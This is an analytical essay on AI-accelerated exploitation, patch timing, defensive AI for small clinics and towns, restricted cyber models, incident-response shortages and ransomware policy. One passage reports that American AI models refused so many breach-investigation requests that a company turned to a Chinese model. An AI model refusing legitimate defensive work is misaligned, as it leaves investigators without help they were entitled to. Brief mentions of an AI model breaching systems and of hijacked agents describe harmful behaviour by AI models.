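A fix can help attackers by showing them what was wrong. In the past, the public notice of a flaw rarely contained enough detail to build an attack, and many attacks began only after a researcher had published a working demonstration. AI makes it much easier to build an attack from public information. One of the two authors, Murphy or Stone, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions of several serious flaws and the history of changes to the code to break into test systems within hours.

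An organization's days of exposure equal the time it takes to install a fix minus the time attackers take to build a working attack, or zero if the organization is faster. The following figures are illustrative.

| Time to install the fix | Exposed days if attacks begin after 30 days | Exposed days if attacks begin after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 0 | 1 |
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
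| 45 days | 15 | 44 |

An organization that patches in two days used to be safe and is now exposed for one day per flaw. One that takes 45 days used to be exposed for 15 days and is now exposed for 44. Only about a third of British businesses have a policy of updating within 14 days, and even they would now be exposed for almost two weeks.

Patching speed mattered less in 2017. Microsoft released a fix about two months before WannaCry exploited the flaw, so an organization that took 45 days to install it would have escaped the attack.

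Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding and breaking into an exposed machine. The risk is about 14% over 15 days and 36% over 44 days. If cheap agents raised the daily chance to 3%, the risk over 44 days would be about 74%, but an organization that patches in two days would face a risk of only about 6%.

Automatic updating moves an organization to the top row without using any of the technician's time. It works only for software that has an automatic updater, and only if the machine is left on and allowed to restart. It also can't stop an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet. In 2025 Microsoft released a fix for SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and Chinese state hackers began using a similar, unpatched flaw within days.

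Hospitals have good reason to be nervous about automatic updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and some hospitals postponed operations. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Murphy and Stone warn that updating essential systems can disrupt an organization's work, particularly when the systems are not in the cloud or the organization wrote the software itself. At a clinic, an update might stop the X-ray workstation from sending images to the records system while the front desk keeps working normally.

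For ordinary office computers, the risk of a faulty automatic update is probably worth taking. Suppose a clinic loses one working day every two years to faulty updates. Neprash and colleagues found that ransomware disrupted care for an average of about 16 days in the American attacks whose length they knew. Counting only lost days, automatic updating would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by a little more than three percentage points. This calculation doesn't suit a machine that keeps a patient alive, because an hour's failure could do more harm than a month of working from paper charts.

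A hospital can update its office computers immediately and test updates on clinical machines first. If testing takes three days and attacks begin after one, the clinical machines are exposed for two days per flaw. That is still far better than 44 days, but the hospital needs someone to do the testing.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which shares Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations, is the largest reported use of AI to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly two months. The count is the company's own, and the announcement doesn't include how many of the flaws partners had fixed.

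At first, fixing flaws clearly lagged behind finding them. According to a letter from Representative Latta's office, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced the project on April 7, though software makers had had little time to respond. Anthropic now describes checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck. It says many partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches.

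Academic tests provide older evidence from outside the companies. Zhuo and colleagues collected the best published results as of February 2026. Agents repaired 22.3% of the flaws in SEC-bench, a set of security problems. On two tests of recognizing vulnerable code, the best scores were 12.9% and 77.8%. Agents generally did better on short pieces of code than on whole projects. These scores predate Mythos Preview, and current models would probably do much better. Still, the large gap between tests is a reason to distrust any single percentage in an advertisement.

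Results from one organization's own systems are even harder to judge. Anthropic claims that a state security team used its products to find more than 40 flaws within hours, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. It would help to know how many were serious, how many reports were wrong and how many flaws the state has fixed. If the tools were as unreliable as the model that Carlini and colleagues tested on browser extensions, a town's IT worker would have to investigate nearly three reports to find each real flaw, then repair it.

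A small organization that writes no software has little use for defensive agents that find flaws in code. A clinic, for example, can't fix a flaw that an agent finds in its records program, because only the supplier can change the code.

### Could an agent watch the clinic at night?

Detection could help the clinic more directly, because nobody watches its network now. In the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, agents defending simulated networks stopped some attacks completely and slowed others. There is much less public evidence from small organizations, and it mostly shows that people are buying such tools.

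Jenkins (2026) reports a survey in which security chiefs in 23 American states said they were using generative AI for security, and those in 21 more states planned to do so within a year. Utah uses an AI tool to scan its network traffic and server logs every day. Alan Fuller, the state's chief information officer, says outsiders scan its networks more than a billion times a day, and he worries that the tool isn't enough. Neither the survey nor the account of Utah's tool includes a rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

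False alarms could easily make monitoring useless to the clinic. Suppose its computers produce 50,000 logins, file transfers and connections a day, and a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000. That makes five false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year. If the clinic has one real intrusion a year, more than 99.9% of the alarms are false. Checking each alarm for ten minutes would take about six hours a week, more than a third of the technician's two working days.

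An agent might make a real difference here. If it investigated every alarm and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 91 a year would be left, and checking them would take some 15 hours. At 50 cents of computing per alarm, the agent would cost around $900 a year before the supplier's charges. These numbers are invented, and Murphy and Stone caution that running models continually could be expensive. A supplier that wanted to convince small customers could publish its actual number of false alarms per client each week, the share of planted test intrusions it caught, and its total price.

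An alarm at 3 a.m. on Saturday still needs someone to respond. The clinic could let the agent disconnect suspicious machines by itself, but doing so for each of the 91 remaining false alarms would cut off a working computer almost twice a week. The clinic might let the agent disconnect a machine only when the signs are unmistakable, such as a program encrypting hundreds of files, and have it phone a person about anything else. The clinic would also have to oversee this agent like any other, because an attacker who hijacked an agent that can disconnect machines could easily shut the clinic down.

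### Who gets the strongest defensive models?

The first Glasswing partners included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). On June 2, 2026, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. They added industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Many were companies or nonprofits that maintain software for others. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

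By that standard, a clinic with twelve employees will never qualify, though the maker of its records software might. This is a sensible way to distribute a scarce model, because the clinic would get the software maker's fixes through updates, and its own technician could do very little with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic restricts the model because attackers could use the same skills that help defenders find flaws. It says safeguards would have to block misuse without blocking legitimate work, and that it has not yet built good enough ones and knows of no other developer that has. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so it wanted the most widely used software repaired first. The open-weight model Kimi K3 showed in July that defenders had only a short head start.

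OpenAI chose to release two versions of its models, a widely available one with strong safeguards and a more permissive one for vetted defenders in its Trusted Access program. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said this approach would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. In April, the company was also working with state governments to get them access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, its permissive model at the time.

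Some states evidently thought this was too slow. Axios reported that in May 2026 senior security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join the projects that test new models' cyber abilities. That month, Senator Chuck Schumer complained to the Department of Homeland Security that it had no effective plan for coordinating with state and local governments. In his letter, which Senate Democrats published, he pointed out that the department had suspended funding for the center that shares warnings with them.

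The companies responded with briefings. Anthropic's drew more than 100 senior public-sector technology officials in May, according to Jenkins. An executive order in early June directed the homeland security secretary to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for state and local governments, utilities and hospitals. The order also set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies would find and fix software flaws together, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Even CISA, the agency that advises towns on security, got Mythos Preview only around June 10, two months after the announcement. The agency still lacked clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

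Anthropic then started a program offering state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits for its models. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each and get weekly training. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) implies that the credits cover Mythos, but StateScoop reports that they are for publicly available models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and that the program is separate from Glasswing. StateScoop's account is more detailed and agrees with what Anthropic told Jenkins beforehand. The program therefore gave real help to the states that had asked to join the restricted projects, but it did not give them access to the restricted model.

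The program is also small. At $100,000 per participant, the money would cover 150 governments, and the United States has about 90,000 local governments. According to GovTech, the first group was limited to 100 members. California and Texas were among the first to join, and both already have security staff who can use the credits.

Access can also disappear suddenly. On June 12 the federal government, citing national security, made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5, its newer cyber model, and Fable 5, its consumer model. More than a hundred technology and security executives protested that this had "taken the best models away from defenders," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Two weeks later the government let around 100 organizations, including public agencies and private companies, use Mythos 5 again, according to Berker (2026),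 in *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*. A small organization would have had no say in these decisions, even if its security supplier depended on the model.

Safeguards on public models can also hinder defenders. A letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) describes a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a breach by an OpenAI model, because American models refused too many of its requests. Investigators, like attackers, ask about malicious code and stolen passwords. A large company can get its staff vetted in advance, but a clinic will rarely think of this before it needs help, so its investigators would need to be vetted already.

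The restrictions probably hurt small organizations less than their shortage of staff does. Axios reports that some state and local bodies aren't even trying to get the strongest models, because they couldn't act on the results. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks said that adding AI to bad security produces "a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve." Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 technology and financial organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged everyone to make cyber defense "an immediate leadership priority." The clinic's manager might agree, but with a technician only two days a week, the clinic would have little staff time to act on that advice.

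### The accounting firm, the town hall and the water plant

An accounting firm that rents standard cloud services for email, files and bookkeeping stands to gain the most from defensive AI. Its providers can use the best models to review code, and they install fixes on their own servers without the customer doing anything. They can also look for suspicious logins across millions of accounts, which gives them much better data than one office could collect. The firm still has to turn on two-factor authentication, remove former employees' accounts and let its laptops update themselves. Defensive AI may well close most of the gap between this firm and a large one in exposure to break-ins through software flaws, but it won't stop the bookkeeper from paying a false invoice.

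A town hall with old servers in the basement gains much less. An agent could list its machines and rank the repairs, which would help a new IT worker who had inherited no records. But many of the repairs will be slow or expensive, and some programs no longer have a maker to fix them. California's emergency services agency, Cal OES, warns in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* that gaps in patching, supplier oversight and knowledge of one's own machines could become financial and operational risks faster than before. Equifax had far more money than any town and still missed key goals after two years of modernizing. For the next few years, attackers' tools will probably improve faster than such a town can replace its servers. The town may do better to spend its limited staff time moving ordinary services such as email to a good provider than searching the old servers for more flaws.

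Medical and industrial equipment improves even more slowly, because a fix has to pass through several companies. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed was found in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic. Web servers and browsers got the simple fix quickly. Owners of equipment with a built-in web page, such as industrial controllers, had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the software. According to Murphy and Stone, this took weeks, and never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

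Suppose a water plant gets updates for its pump controllers at a maintenance visit 180 days after each fix is released. If attacks begin one day after the release instead of 30, the plant's exposure rises from 150 days to 179. The plant was already exposed most of the time, so faster attacks change less than a larger number of attackers would. Cutting the controllers off from the internet protects them while they wait for an update, and also when no fix exists. An agent can still help by watching the plant's network for unusual commands, but it should call an operator rather than shut off a pump itself.

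## Who protects an organization that cannot protect itself?

A water plant's operator can shut off a pump that an intruder has tampered with, but the plant then needs specialists to find the intruder and rebuild the controls. In the autumn of 2026, such specialists were hard to hire. Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll, three large American incident response companies, told NBC News that they had never seen so many attacks, the Hindustan Times reports. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said that response companies were turning down most of the organizations that approached them. Kroll had told some new clients that it couldn't take on their full recovery.

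Carmakal was not yet alarmed in April 2025, when he said that Mandiant handled more than 1,000 incidents a year and that AI had not meaningfully helped anyone break in, according to ITPro's *Foreign AI model launches may have improved trust in US AI developers*. The shortage seems to have developed quickly. On October 29, 2026 alone, the response company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June, its chief executive told Reuters in the survey that The Business Times published.

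Response companies benefit somewhat from talk of a shortage, because they sell contracts that guarantee a place in the queue. But they also lose revenue when they refuse a victim. Sophos and Huntress, whose incident counts had not risen, may have had room for some of the victims who were refused elsewhere.

### Why small victims wait longest

A retainer is a contract that guarantees an organization a place in the queue for help, and the organization has to sign it before anything goes wrong. Google Cloud's *Tackle breaches confidently* advertises a Mandiant retainer with terms agreed in advance and a two-hour response time. When calls surged, response companies served their retainer clients before organizations without one.

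| | Ordinary month | Calls up 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the company can handle | 100 | 100 |
| Calls from retainer clients | 60 | 96 |
| Calls from other victims | 30 | 48 |
| Other victims who get help | 30 | 4 |

Every caller gets help in an ordinary month, but after the surge only 4 of the 48 callers without a retainer do. Hiring 10% more staff would raise that to 14, but Kroll's head of incident response said that hiring takes time and that accepting too many cases could lower the quality of the work.

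The clinic would be among the 48. It can't easily justify a yearly fee for a service it may need once in twenty years, and a company choosing between two callers has reason to prefer the bigger job. The clinic may also call late because nobody notices the intruder until Monday. If every clinic bought a retainer, only the order of the queue would change, unless the fees paid for more responders.

Incident response help was scarce even before AI agents. In 2023 a Mandiant executive said demand "always seems to outpace the supply," according to Dark Reading's *Renewed Focus on Incident Response Brings New Competitors and Partnerships*. Still, Sygnia's figures suggest it turned away few callers in an ordinary week. A shared pool of specialists works well when organizations need help at different times. If one flaw or one busy gang hits hundreds of them at once, there will be too few specialists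 to help them all.

### What can small organizations share?

The other ways of sharing protection have the same weakness to different degrees.

| Form | Cost to the organization | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service provider | Monthly fee | Updates, backups, sometimes monitoring | One breach can reach every client |
| Cyber insurance | Premium, plus required controls | Money, and often lawyers and responders | Exclusions, and many claims at once |
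| University clinics and volunteers | Little or nothing | Advice, inventories, basic repairs | Few people, seldom on call |
| State or national response team | Taxes | Emergencies | Too small for many victims at once |

A managed service provider needs powerful access to its clients' machines, and a criminal who takes over that access can use it to attack them. Criminals did this to more than 20 local governments in Texas in 2019. In July 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in software made by Kaseya, which many such providers use. They reached fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers but as many as 1,500 businesses that relied on those customers.

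A clinic may still be right to hire a provider. Suppose a provider cuts the yearly chance of a serious breach at each of its 50 clients from 5% to 2%, but adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach that reaches all of them. Each client's risk falls by about half. But in a country with 1,000 such providers, about five breaches a year would each leave 50 organizations needing rescue in the same week. Clients can limit the damage by keeping a backup that the provider's own accounts can't delete.

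Insurance pays for recovery, and an insurer often has responders and lawyers under contract, so an insured clinic may get help sooner. The insurer expects certain precautions in return. International Control Services, an Illinois manufacturer, suffered a ransomware attack, and in 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel its policy because the firm had overstated its use of two-factor authentication. The firm agreed to give up the policy. A manager who fills in the insurer's form without a technician's help could easily make the same mistake.

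Insurers also fear having to pay many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small firms, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $40,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about $8 million a year and will almost never pay more than $10 million. If one flaw in a shared product hits a fifth of the firms, it owes $80 million. Insurers therefore limit or exclude coverage for some of these events. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude catastrophic state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies. A clinic may never find out whether a state was behind the attack on it.

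At university cybersecurity clinics, supervised students help towns, charities and small firms. The University of California, Berkeley, has run one since 2018. Students can make the inventory that the technician never gets to, or set up two-factor authentication, at almost no cost to the client. But they graduate, and few can spend a week in May rebuilding a billing system. If 50 universities each helped 16 organizations a year, they would need more than a century to help each of America's about 90,000 local governments once. Michigan and Ohio have volunteer cybersecurity corps that the state can call on in an emergency.

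A government team like the one that helped St. Paul has an advantage over any company because it can help a hospital before a richer victim with a better contract.

### What does the United States still provide?

For more than 20 years, federal money gave American towns and states free membership in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs. MS-ISAC gathers data from members' networks, sends warnings and recommends defenses. In March 2025 the government announced a $10 million cut, and the remaining money ran out at the end of September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). MS-ISAC began charging its members.

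MS-ISAC membership fell from 18,574 organizations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Washington State's departure, caused by a budget deficit, cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, only 254 get a free or discounted membership. Leaving can also make insurance harder to afford, because insurers consider membership when they assess a customer.

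It is hard to tell whether the loss has led to more breaches. Kentucky reviewed its own programs and decided membership was not worth the money, and the center's chief executive says its intelligence is as good as before. Its sensors lost only a little coverage, so the remaining members may notice little difference. But a town that left no longer gets the warnings, and it probably can't afford a commercial substitute.

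CISA defended the change as a shift to direct support through grants, free tools and expert advice. But the main source of such grants, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, also expired in September 2025, according to SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance*. The program had provided $1 billion since 2021, and states had to spend at least 80% of their share on local governments. Associations of state and local officials want $300 million a year, and bills in both houses would extend the program through 2033, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). Technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew it in November 2026, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

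These sums are small for each town. If 80% of $300 million were split equally among 90,000 local governments, each would get about $2,700 a year, which wouldn't pay a technician for a month. The money buys more when a state purchases one monitoring service for all its towns. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill with $50 million a year to make MS-ISAC free again, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. That is only about $2,600 for each of the 19,000 organizations MS-ISAC used to serve, but it would fund a shared service that already exists.

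CISA has fewer people to provide the promised direct support. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by mid-2026 the Trump administration had "dramatically downsized" the agency, and that many local officials didn't know how far they could rely on it. CISA replied that it regularly gives them intelligence, expertise and free tools. At a House hearing around May 2026, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that the federal government had "dramatically pulled back" just as the threat was about to accelerate.

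The law behind these warnings is a 2015 act that protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about attacks. It lapsed twice in a year, and Congress then extended it only to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who has free speech concerns, has held up a longer renewal, and industry groups warn that the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws depends on the act (Federal News Network, 2026, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*).

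### Does a minimum standard work?

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme sets out what small organizations should do first. Since 2014 it has certified those that meet a minimum standard in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, updates, user accounts and protection against malicious software. Certified organizations have to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. The smallest firms pay a little over £300 for the basic certificate, and most British organizations with a turnover below £20 million get £25,000 of cyber insurance with it. The scheme partly answers Nather's question about what a fifty-person company should buy.

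The British government says that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. That is better outcome data than most security schemes have, but it doesn't show that the certificate caused the difference, because careful firms are more likely to apply for one. If those firms would have made 60% fewer claims anyway, the scheme cut their claims from 40% of the usual rate to 8%, which is a large effect. If they would have made 90% fewer anyway, the certificate added very little. A trial that offered free certification to randomly chosen firms could measure how much certification itself reduces claims.

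The 14-day rule dates from a time when attackers took longer to exploit a newly fixed flaw. Only a few percent of British businesses hold a certificate.

### Who should have to act?

The law could require the remaining organizations to secure their networks. A neglected network hurts people who had no say in its security, such as patients whose records criminals publish or another firm that criminals attack through it. A legal duty would also give a technician an argument to bring to a reluctant board. But many security tasks take about as long at a small organization as at a large one. Sixty hours of paperwork a year is five hours per employee at a clinic of twelve, and three minutes per employee at a company of 1,200. If the clinic's technician spends that time on forms, the paperwork may be complete while the clinic's remote-access program remains unpatched. Fining the clinic afterwards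 would leave it less money for repairs.

The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for 18 sectors, largely exempts small organizations for this reason. It generally applies to organizations with at least 50 employees, or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. The clinic would be exempt, but the directive would cover a medium-sized managed service provider that looked after its systems. That seems sensible, since the provider has the staff to comply and its improvements reach every client.

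However, an organization's size is a poor measure of the harm a breach can do. National Public Data had a handful of employees but held billions of records. NIS2 allows for this by covering some small organizations, such as a country's only provider of an essential service. It also makes larger organizations look after their suppliers' security, so an exempt firm may still get a different questionnaire from each of its ten biggest customers. A shared certificate would save it from answering them all.

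Software suppliers could do much of the work of protecting small organizations. If a supplier spends $1 million making its product secure by default, with two-factor authentication and automatic updates switched on, the cost is $100 for each of 10,000 clinics. Having each clinic pay someone $300 to change the settings would cost $3 million in total, and many clinics won't do it. Suppliers have had little reason to make this investment while their contracts limit their liability to roughly a year's fees.

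From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings and, in most cases, at least five years of security updates. Suppliers will probably pass on some of the cost, and some may drop products that few customers use. Many software makers are small firms, which is why the act exempts volunteers who give away free software.

Liability is harder to get right than default settings, and a right to sue helps an organization without a lawyer less than a required default does. A court would have to decide whether the clinic lost its records because of a flaw in the program or because nobody installed the fix. The supplier can also afford a longer lawsuit. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, count software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them, so a patient might have a claim that the clinic doesn't.

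Whatever the default settings, someone still has to be paid to watch a town's network at night, so there is a case for public money. Warnings from one town's sensors also protect other towns, and no single town will pay for that benefit. But free services can encourage towns to put off their own spending, and some of the money goes to places that would have managed without it. Costa Rica's hospitals also showed that someone still has to install donated licenses. Subsidies for shared staff avoid more of these problems than subsidies for products, but they are of little use if the funding ends every few years, as it did at MS-ISAC.

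### Would a ban on ransom payments help?

On December 3, 2026, the British government announced that it would ban schools, councils, hospitals and other public bodies from paying ransoms. The ban would also cover operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Zorz's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that it would apply to demands over stolen data as well as encrypted files. The government planned to include the ban in a National Security Bill. It had not yet given a start date or settled the penalties, though organizations that pay could face fines, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*.

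Private firms outside the ban could still pay ransoms. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours, but small ones would not. The government had earlier wanted all other victims to notify officials before paying, but the announcement did not mention this, according to Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. The exemption saves small firms some work but leaves the government poorly informed about them. Just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware in the past year, compared with an earlier official estimate of about 19,000 attacks a year.

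The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) found that 72% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organizations it covered. Respondents chose to take part, and more than half of the organizations among them had at least 250 employees, so the results are weak evidence of what small organizations think.

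Specialists are more doubtful. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), Jamie MacColl of the British defense think tank said most ransomware criminals are opportunists who wouldn't take a limited British ban into account, though a full ban might get their attention. Invented figures illustrate his point. Suppose 30% of British victims pay an average of $100,000. If a ban covered a tenth of victims, who would otherwise pay at the same rate, and all of them obeyed it, criminals' average revenue per victim would fall from $30,000 to $27,000.

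| | Share of victims who pay | Average income per break-in |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 30% | $30,000 |
| Ban on public bodies and infrastructure | 27% | $27,000 |
| Ban on everyone, which nine in ten payers obey | 3% | $3,000 |

If a break-in costs a gang $5,000 in labor, the partial ban changes almost nothing, while the full ban makes the attacks unprofitable. But if an agent cuts the cost to $200, the attacks stay profitable even under the full ban. Cheaper attacks therefore weaken the case that any ban would deter gangs. The assumed 30% is plausible, since Zorz cites an estimate by the research company Chainalysis that fewer than 30% of victims paid in 2025.

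Criminals might also respond to the ban by choosing other victims. The government won't publish a list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers, and its spokesperson didn't tell Martin how it would deter attackers who can't tell which operators are covered. Anyone can recognize a school or a council, however. RUSI's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals*, a guest commentary, predicts that gangs will move on to victims like a local grocer, who may pay the ransom but has far less help. The ban would therefore either leave hospitals no safer, if criminals ignore it, or shift some of the danger to small firms, if they respond to it.

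The ban could still help by reducing criminals' income and forcing public bodies to prepare. Jen Ellis, a member of an international ransomware task force, told the BBC that it could encourage organizations to become more resilient, though she was "somewhat cynical" that it would stop attacks. An executive at the security company OPSWAT pointed out that many public bodies already have policies against paying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. For those bodies, the law would mainly remove the option of making an exception.

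Hospitals are the most likely to want an exemption from a ban on ransom payments. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs medical tests, delayed thousands of appointments and procedures at London hospitals. Some respondents to the consultation wanted exceptions for schools and hospitals, and techUK's *Government presses on with plans to address ransomware threat* describes calls for narrow exemptions where lives are in danger. But such an exemption would reward gangs for endangering patients, because a gang that had encrypted a hospital's billing records would have a reason to attack its intensive care unit as well.

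Paying the ransom is also less reliable than it seems. JadePuffer's victim could not have recovered its settings by paying, because the agent never saved the key. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that an American firm agreed in October 2026 to pay a gang, but the criminals told it to wait because they were too busy. Tested backups give a hospital a better way to recover, though few of the attacked providers in the American study are known to have restored their data from backups.

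The guest commentary for RUSI proposed that Britain accredit private responders to advise victims, arguing that they offered "scalable capacity that government alone cannot match." It appeared several months before response companies began turning victims away. A government that forbids a hospital to pay a ransom could instead guarantee it a response team and pay for regular tests of its backups. The £90 million that accompanies the ban is meant for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which could still legally pay a ransom. Hospitals and councils will need other funding, and the December announcement did not promise them a response team.
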